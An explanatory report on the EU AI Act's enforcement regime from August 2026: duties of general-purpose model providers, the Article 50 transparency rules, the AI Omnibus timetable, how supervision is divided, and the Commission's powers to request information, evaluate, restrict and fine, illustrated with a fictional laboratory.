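# EU AI Act: enforcement over general-purpose AI and the Article 50 transparency rules from August 2026

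## What began to apply on 2 August 2026, and to whom

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a small number of practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, imposes transparency rules on chatbots and AI-generated content, and places separate duties on companies that develop large general-purpose models. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they put their products on the EU market or people in the EU use the output.

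On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained powers to investigate, correct and fine providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These providers had already had duties under the Act for a year, but no regulator could enforce them. The transparency rules in Article 50 began to apply the same day. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots now have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes need a label, and generated content has to carry machine-readable marks. The main rules for high-risk systems were also due to start that day, but the EU's legislators postponed them in July.

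### A model, a chatbot and a shop

A company's obligations under the Act depend on whether the product is a model or a system, and on whether the company provides it or uses it. Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software company builds a customer-service chatbot on that model and markets it under its own brand. A shop subscribes to the chatbot and puts it on its website.

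The laboratory's product is a model, the trained component that turns an input into an output. It needs at least an interface before a customer can use it. The chatbot is an AI system, which the Act defines in part as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The full definition is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

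A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, whether for payment or for free. In the example, the laboratory is the provider of the model and the software company is the provider of the chatbot. The shop is a deployer because it uses the chatbot under its own authority and for its business. The laboratory has to document its model and publish a summary of what it trained the model on. The software company has to design the chatbot so that customers learn they are talking to a machine. The shop does not have to give customers a separate notice under that rule, but if it uses an image generator to put a fake image of a celebrity in an advertisement, it has to label the advertisement.

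These roles depend on what a company does, so they can change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026, "the Article 50 guidelines") give several examples. A shop would be a provider if it built its own chatbot and ran it under its own name, or if it bought a generative system, retrained it on new data and put the result into service under its own name. In the second case, the original supplier would stay responsible for the original system. A company that makes deepfakes with its own in-house generator is both provider and deployer.

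Other participants have neither role. A company is not a deployer if it commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. A platform that only hosts content others have made is not a deployer either. Employees who act on their employer's instructions are not separate deployers.

Private individuals have no deployer duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. In the European Commission's example, someone who makes a personal Christmas card with a deepfake on it does not have to label the picture, but the provider of the image generator must still mark it. Article 50 also applies to AI systems released under free and open-source licences.

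### General-purpose models and the two computing thresholds

A GPAI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. Deciding whether a model fits that description takes judgement, so the Commission set an indicative test in its 2025 guidelines for providers of GPAI models. A model counts as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with more computing power that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

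The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model does not present systemic risks. The Commission may also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

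A common rule of thumb is that training computation equals roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just over the lower threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the presumption of systemic risk applies.

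Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of GPAI models to:

- keep technical documentation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers that publicly release a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, with a similar exception for open models.

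Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Systemic risks are large in scale, and the European Commission lists cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights.

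### The calendar after the AI Omnibus

The present timetable comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law generally known as the AI Omnibus. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June. The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the 2 August date it was meant to change.

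| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers, for models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; the Article 50 transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026; new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material |
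| 2 August 2027 | Duties of GPAI model providers, for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as employment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The largest change concerns high-risk systems. The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 and were delayed by sixteen months. Those for regulated products were due on 2 August 2027 and were delayed by twelve. The European Parliament and Council justified the delays by citing late technical standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. Without standards, companies would have had to meet detailed requirements with no agreed way to show compliance.

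The Omnibus also gave providers of existing generators four more months to mark their output, and it added the new bans. It did not change the duties of model providers, the start date of the Commission's powers over them, or the rest of Article 50. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the law as a broad pause. That warning is fair for anyone who makes or uses generative AI, because most of the rules that concern them started on time.

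The transition rules for products already on the market differ between models and systems. The law firm WSGR notes that providers of models from before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission may therefore already investigate one of a laboratory's models while an older one, still on sale, does not yet have to meet the same duties. Article 50 has no such general transition, so a chatbot launched in 2023 had to meet the disclosure rule on 2 August 2026, the same day as new ones. If it also generates text or images, its provider had until December to mark that output.

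According to the European Commission, nobody has to go back and mark or label images, audio or video generated before 2 August 2026. For text on matters of public interest, the publication date also counts, so an article generated in July and published in August needs a label unless an exception applies.

### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 consists of four separate duties, two for providers and two for deployers:

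- Under Article 50(1), providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial.
- Under Article 50(3), deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must tell the people exposed to them that the system is operating.
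- Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must also disclose that AI wrote or altered a text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

More than one duty can apply to the same product. If a chatbot also makes pictures, its provider may have to both give the notice and mark the pictures, and a company that uses it to produce a deepfake must also label the deepfake. All four duties have exceptions for certain law enforcement uses. Any required information must reach people clearly and no later than their first encounter with the system or the content, so a sentence in the terms of use is not enough.

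Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform everyone exposed to them, including children. Emotion recognition systems infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, while biometric categorisation systems use such data to sort people into groups, for instance by age. The duty covers both live analysis and later analysis of recordings. The European Commission gives two examples of suitable notices. One is a pop-up, shown before a computer game starts, stating that the game records players' faces to capture their emotions. The other is a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age. The notice need not explain why the system is running, although data protection law may require that separately. Giving notice does not make the system lawful. The Act bans emotion recognition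 at work and in education, apart from medical and safety uses, and classifies the rest as high-risk. Because of the Omnibus, the main high-risk safeguards will not apply until December 2027, so for sixteen months the notice is the main protection the AI Act itself gives people whose emotions are analysed by a permitted system. EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), a summary from the EU's diplomatic service, wrongly lists these tools among the content that needs labels and marks. The duty is to inform the person under analysis, and there may be no content to label.

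### Who enforces what

Three sets of authorities share supervision. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises GPAI models throughout the EU and some AI systems. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible when EU institutions, bodies and agencies provide or use AI. The Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, so the Office is not an independent regulator, unlike many countries' data protection authorities.

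Only the Commission enforces the duties of GPAI model providers. For AI systems, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility in two situations. The first is where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the GPAI model it is built on. The Omnibus added the extension to company groups. Without it, a firm could have changed its regulator by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary. The second is where the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, generally when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

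In the example of the shop, the AI Office supervises the laboratory's model, and a national authority supervises the chatbot because a different company built it. If the laboratory had sold its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, the AI Office would supervise both. The shop answers to its national authority in either case. The AI Office is responsible for a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. Because the duty to label deepfakes and news text falls on deployers, national authorities handle nearly all of its enforcement, even if the tool came from a company that the AI Office supervises.

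Even where one company made both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise systems related to regulated products such as medical devices, systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. For systems inside very large platforms, the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act come first, though the AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act.

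A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it. The authority must give reasons, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. Members of the public and businesses can complain directly to the Office through an online tool. Whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model have separate channels.

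For the systems it supervises, the AI Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority and more specific powers set out in the Omnibus. It can inspect business premises, order access to a system, make a company's promises legally binding and impose periodic penalty payments. Its powers over models come from different articles of the Act, which have separate fines. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and, since the Omnibus, somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two figures. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

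This division is fairly clear on paper, but it depends on every member state having named and funded its authorities, as the European Commission said when it announced the start of enforcement.

### What the codes and guidelines are worth in law

Articles 50, 53 and 55 are short, and much of the practical detail is in documents that are not law, including two voluntary codes. The GPAI Code of Practice of 2025 covers the duties of model providers. The Transparency Code, which the Commission published in June 2026, covers marking and labelling under Article 50(2) and (4). More than 180 organisations had signed it by the time the rules began to apply. Neither code covers the chatbot notice or the notice about emotion recognition.

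According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have formally assessed the Transparency Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. The Commission calls signing it a "straightforward, predictable, and legally certain" way to do so. In the recitals to the Omnibus, however, the European Parliament and Council say that codes of practice have limited legal effect and, in particular, provide no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption, which official EU technical standards can provide, would require an authority to start by assuming that a company following the text complies with the law. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through a binding act. The Commission can still lay down common rules for marking and labelling if it finds a code inadequate, but for now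 it has no occasion to do so.

The two descriptions are compatible, but "legally certain" overstates the benefit, because a court could still find that a company followed the code and broke the law. Signatories get easier supervision. Authorities will concentrate on whether a signatory has done what the code says, and they may count its commitments in its favour when they set a fine. A signatory that opts out of one section loses the benefit for that section. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. The Commission expects it to compare its own measures with those in the code and explain any gaps, and the company may face more requests for information.

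The Article 50 guidelines have even less formal weight. They are the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the Act, which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret authoritatively. But they are the most detailed account of what the authorities are likely to expect, and most of the worked examples that lawyers discuss come from them.

The Commission published the transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began, but only as an approved draft. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the guidelines would apply only once formally adopted, which would happen when all the translations were ready. The Commission adopted them in November, after the duties had begun. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers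 of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now offers the text in 23 languages.

For about three months, companies had binding duties, but the Commission's guidelines interpreting them did not yet officially apply. This probably made little difference to companies, because the English text was public, the guidelines would not have been binding even if adopted, and WSGR was already calling them final on 3 August. The gap could matter more in a dispute over a penalty. Under the amended Act, member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set and apply their penalty rules, and it is debatable whether the guidelines already counted when the Commission had approved but not yet adopted them.

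## The Commission's powers over a model provider, step by step

Halden is a fictional laboratory with headquarters in Canada and a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. In autumn 2026 it starts selling access in the EU to a new general-purpose model, which it trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Halden therefore has the duties that apply to every model provider and the extra duties for systemic risk.

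Only the Commission can enforce these duties, under Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed procedure. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), so for eight days the Commission had its new powers but not yet the rules for running an evaluation or a fining case.

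### How a case begins

The Commission can examine a provider without suspecting a breach. Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories follow the GPAI Code of Practice. Much of this monitoring happens through "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces systemic risks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on the European Commission's help site, describes these dialogues as the Commission's first tool of choice. They began in 2025, and the Commission expects to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient.

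Other companies can also start a case. Suppose a Portuguese software firm builds a tool for drafting medical letters on Halden's model, and Halden refuses to explain the model's known limits. The firm has a right to complain because it is a "downstream provider", a company that provides an AI system containing someone else's model. According to ai-act-law.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, the complaint must name a point of contact at Halden, describe the facts, and explain which provisions Halden has infringed and why. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also asks the firm to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider. The firm emails a signed form, in any official EU language, and receives a reference number. The Commission gives no deadline for its decision.

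The firm has to identify itself. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, an article in an advertising trade publication, notes that the Commission keeps personal data from a complaint for ten years after closing the file, and that the company under complaint can see the file when it defends itself. PPC Land expects this to limit how often firms complain about a supplier they depend on. That seems likely, especially where changing models would mean rebuilding the product. The AI Office has an anonymous whistleblower tool with a secure inbox for follow-up questions, but it is for individuals with a professional connection to a provider, such as Halden's own engineers, so a customer company cannot use it to pursue its own dispute anonymously.

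Members of the public have no direct way to complain about models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* covers AI systems under the AI Office's supervision and excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, so a novelist who believes that Halden has no proper copyright policy cannot use it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an online guide to the Act, suggests an indirect route through Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority and does not clearly limit complaints to AI systems. Under Article 88, that authority can then ask the Commission to use its powers over the model. The Institute accepts that this reading is untested. The route is also limited in practice, because the authority may make such a request only where necessary and proportionate for its own tasks, which mostly concern systems.

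The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

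### From dialogue to a formal request

If the panel sends an alert about the ability of Halden's model to help with cyberattacks, the AI Office may first invite Halden to a "structured dialogue". The Act provides for one before a request for information, a request for access to the model or an order to take measures, but the Office can skip it each time. An invitation restarts the period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

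The next step is a request for information, in which the Commission may ask for the documentation Halden must keep under Articles 53 and 55 and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to show that an infringement is likely. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work. According to *Article 91*, the European Commission's page with the official text, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Halden may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible if their answer is wrong or incomplete.

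If the deadline is too short, Halden can ask for an extension before it expires, giving reasons. Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission then considers whether Halden has justified the extension and whether a delay would harm the investigation. The period for replying starts on the working day after the event that triggers it, so if the Commission's request arrives on a Friday, the period normally starts on Monday.

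EU investigations often distinguish between a "simple request", which a company may decline to answer, and a binding decision, which it must obey. The European Parliament and Council put this distinction into the AI Omnibus for AI systems. Halden would have to answer the AI Office's questions about its chatbot only if the Office asked by decision, but any answer it gave to a simple request would have to be correct and not misleading.

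A model provider that doesn't comply with a request for information under Article 91 risks a fine. Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation provides for a voluntary "simple request" to model providers. The implementing regulation also requires a formal decision when the Commission wants access to a model.

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Halden can ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision addressed to it, normally within two months. It must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision. Halden can challenge a decision ordering access to its model in this way, but it is less certain to be able to challenge an Article 91 request, since the Act does not call it a decision. It might have to state its objections in its reply to the request and repeat them in court if the Commission later fined it.

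### Access to the model and outside evaluators

Suppose Halden replies that its model cannot help an attacker break into a power company's network, but the test records it sends are too limited to support the claim. The Commission may then want to run its own tests on the model.

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may evaluate whether the provider of any GPAI model complies if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. For a model with systemic risk, it may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel, which makes an alert the typical reason but not a condition. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, but it does not need the Board's consent or a court's permission.

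The Commission therefore has to show rather little before it evaluates Halden's model. It must explain the purpose of the evaluation and why it wants access, but it need not prove a breach or even have asked for documents first. A provider whose model has no systemic risk is better protected, because the Commission must first have tried to get the information in writing, and the provider can dispute that what it supplied was insufficient.

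The Act gives only application programming interfaces (APIs) and source code as examples of access. Through an API, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer would. Under its more detailed implementing regulation, the European Commission may also ask for the model's weights, which would let evaluators run the model themselves, and for access to the computers that host it. The Commission may ask to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, which would let evaluators examine how the model arrives at an answer. It can demand every level of access that Halden's own employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that.

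The decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so Halden could not comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. Halden must ensure that no technical restriction materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission may also require Halden to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation, because Halden could otherwise see the test questions and adjust the model to them.

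The law firm CMS commented on the breadth of these access powers in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), which covered the draft published in March. The main limit in the final text is that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If the Commission only wanted to know whether the model refuses certain requests, Halden could reasonably argue that API access was enough and that handing over its weights would create a needless security risk. That argument would be weaker if the Commission were testing whether the model hides abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal.

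The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It may select them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it assesses whether an expert is independent, it must consider:

- any shared ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider;
- earlier appointments by the Commission;
- contracts with Halden or any other provider over at least the previous twelve months.

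These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract with another laboratory does not automatically exclude an expert. This allows some flexibility in choosing experts, since many of the people able to test such models have worked for the companies that make them. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security.

Halden can submit reasoned objections to an expert's appointment, but it has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

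### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

Suppose the evaluators find that the model can plan and carry out much of an intrusion into an industrial network, and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures from the provider "where necessary and appropriate", and ignoring the request can lead to a fine.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission take three kinds of measure against a model provider. It may require the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for instance by completing its documentation or appointing an EU representative. It may require the provider to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. It may also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

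The first kind does not cover Article 55, which contains the additional duties for models with systemic risk. If Halden had simply failed to assess its risks, the Commission could not use the first kind to order an assessment. It could instead evaluate the model and then order Halden to reduce the risk, or it could start proceedings for a fine. This gap may cause delay when the breach is obvious from the documents but the danger is not.

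The text sets no threshold for a withdrawal or recall beyond the general condition that it must be necessary and appropriate. Because such an order could end a large part of Halden's business in the EU, the company would argue that a milder measure was sufficient, such as blocking certain uses or limiting access to verified customers. A recall would also work much better for a model like Halden's, which the company hosts and can switch off, than for one whose weights have been published, because the provider cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

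Halden can try to avoid an order by offering commitments in the structured dialogue, such as stronger safeguards and regular outside testing. The Commission may make these binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding against them by promising to change their conduct. The option is open only to providers of models with systemic risk, and only for commitments to reduce such a risk. Unlike the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, Article 101 doesn't list a breach of binding commitments as a separate ground for a fine. But the Commission can reopen the case and may then order the measures it had set aside.

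The implementing regulation also lets the European Commission order interim measures, a power that does not appear in Articles 91 to 93 or Article 101. The Commission may order them before it opens proceedings for a fine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that the evidence supports at first sight. The order may keep a model off the market, and the regulation sets no maximum duration.

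This is probably the part of the regulation most open to legal challenge. The Act authorised the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings, and Halden could argue that an emergency sales ban is neither. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation merely explains how to do so quickly. That answer is fairly strong for a model already on sale, but weaker if the Commission has not yet considered whether a restriction would be enough.

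Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. The Act's recitals, as reproduced on the documentation site Springlex, describe these rights as a safeguard where the Act's own procedural rights do not go far enough. Under Article 18, an authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before taking a measure. It must also give exact reasons for the measure and inform the company of its legal remedies. In an urgent case, the authority may act without hearing the company first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Halden should therefore get a chance to respond to an interim order, even if only after the order takes effect.

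### Preliminary findings, the file and the reply

If the Commission is considering a fine, it can open proceedings. It can request information, evaluate the model or order measures first, so most of an investigation may be over by the time proceedings open. The Commission must then send Halden its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to respond.

Halden has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply must not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The implementing regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how a large model works, but Halden can ask for an extension and will usually know the subject from the earlier steps.

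Halden can see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must then give Halden every document mentioned in those findings, with other people's business secrets redacted. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, but they must not show it to Halden. Within a week of getting access, they can ask for a version of a particular document that Halden may read. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional cases, and it does not disclose its internal papers or its correspondence with national authorities.

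The arrangement protects competitors and complainants, but it may prevent Halden's engineers from reading the technical evidence they are best placed to rebut. Outside experts can partly make up for this.

The Commission may set a deadline for Halden to identify confidential passages, explain why they are confidential and supply a redacted version. If Halden misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Before disclosing anything Halden has marked as confidential, the Commission must give Halden a week to object and then issue a reasoned decision.

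If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine at this stage, it must close the proceedings by decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings, that provider can comment before the decision. The Commission may reopen the case later, for instance if Halden's information proves misleading or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### Which failures can lead to a fine, and how much

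According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- does not comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- does not comply with a measure under Article 93;
- does not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

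A provider can therefore be fined for obstructing an investigation even if its model meets every other requirement. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, made this point in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Suppose Halden tells the Commission that it tested the model for cyberattack skills and found nothing serious, but leaves out one test in which the model broke into a simulated network. Halden could be fined for this incomplete answer even if a later evaluation showed that its safeguards worked. The Commission would still have to find that the omission was at least negligent. To reduce this risk, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) advises companies to decide in advance who is responsible for replies and to have the replies checked for accuracy.

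The meaning of "relevant provision" is less clear. The Future of Life Institute argues that the term probably covers the main duties in Articles 53 and 55 as well as procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, appointing an EU representative and cooperating with the authorities. On this reading, the Commission could fine Halden for late notification of its model. The wording of Article 101 supports this reading because it does not limit the term to particular duties.

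The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
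| €40 billion (Halden) | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The fines in the first row differ from those for breaches of Article 50, which are capped for small companies at the lower of the two limits. Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue. Its protection is the requirement that fines be proportionate.

The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, reads the 3% as 3% of the whole group's turnover. If Halden had sales of €300 million and belonged to a group with a turnover of €40 billion, the ceiling would be €15 million based on its own turnover and €1.2 billion based on the group's. The official text refers to the turnover of "providers" and doesn't mention groups, so a subsidiary could argue for the lower figure.

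The same ceiling applies to all four failures. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. Those figures match the tier in Article 99 for giving authorities misleading answers about AI systems.

The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must be proportionate and appropriate. The Commission must also consider binding commitments and commitments made under a code of practice. The Act has no table of percentages, so nobody can use it to calculate Halden's likely fine. A short delay in sending documents should lead to a much smaller fine than concealing a dangerous capability for months, although the maximum fine is the same for both.

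Halden can appeal against a fine to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has no express power to inspect a model provider's premises or to impose daily penalties until the provider cooperates. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office both powers for AI systems, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its list of factors for setting an amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits, but neither text grants a power to impose them on model providers. If Halden refused access to its model, the Commission would have to rely on the threat of a fine or on restricting sales. The gap matters less if Halden also runs its own chatbot on the model. The AI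 Office could then inspect Halden's premises over the chatbot, and the Omnibus limits the use of what it finds to the purposes of the AI Act, which also covers the model.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement is continuing, the five years start when it stops. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years. If the Commission's decision is challenged before the Court of Justice, the length of the case is added to that maximum. For example, if Halden gives a misleading answer in March 2027, the Commission can normally fine it until March 2032. A further request in the same investigation in March 2030 would extend the period to March 2035, and later steps could extend it to March 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission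 has another five years to collect it, subject to similar extensions.

### Whether the Commission can act before release

Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a provider places the model on the market or puts it into service. If Halden is still testing a successor to its model in its own offices, the Commission cannot order access to it under Article 92. The Next Web's report that the Commission can now demand to evaluate models before their release in the region is therefore wrong as a general statement.

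However, "on the market" has a broad meaning. The Future of Life Institute explains that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and offers that product in the EU. If Halden used the successor to run its existing chatbot, the Commission could investigate it even before anyone could buy direct access. The Institute thinks the same may apply when another company builds a product on a model sold only outside the EU and brings that product to the EU, but this is unsettled.

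A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be well before release. This duty is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for development work. The notification gives the Commission advance warning but no right to test the model. Once the model is on sale, the Commission can ask for the records of tests that the provider ran before release.

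The Commission would probably find it hard to stop a launch by ordering interim measures. An order can keep a model off the market, but the Commission would need evidence of an infringement, and most of a provider's duties apply only once the model is on the market. A failure to notify might be enough to justify an order before launch. In most cases, the Commission will get access to a model before release only if the provider agrees. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

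### How readily the Commission will use these powers

More broadly, the commentators doubt whether the Commission will go beyond talking to providers. Christoph warns that if structured dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. He also doubts that the office has enough staff. The Future of Life Institute argues that complaints and alerts from others may be important because the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the GPAI Code of Practice and to give them "increased trust".

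The Commission answers that the dialogues are meant to improve providers' practices, and that it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Christoph's account of the Digital Services Act gives some reason to expect that it will. That law's main duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, then later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph believes that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The comparison is limited because the officials enforcing that law had more staff and long experience from competition cases.

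Christoph recommended that the AI Office start with routine information requests to all signatories of the GPAI Code, instead of waiting for something to go wrong. The Commission sent its first requests in August.

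## The first information requests to model providers

The Commission sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents GPAI providers. The letters were headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mätzler thinks the Office now expects providers to have worked out which of its rules cover their models, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the GPAI Code of Practice or found another way to do what the Code requires.

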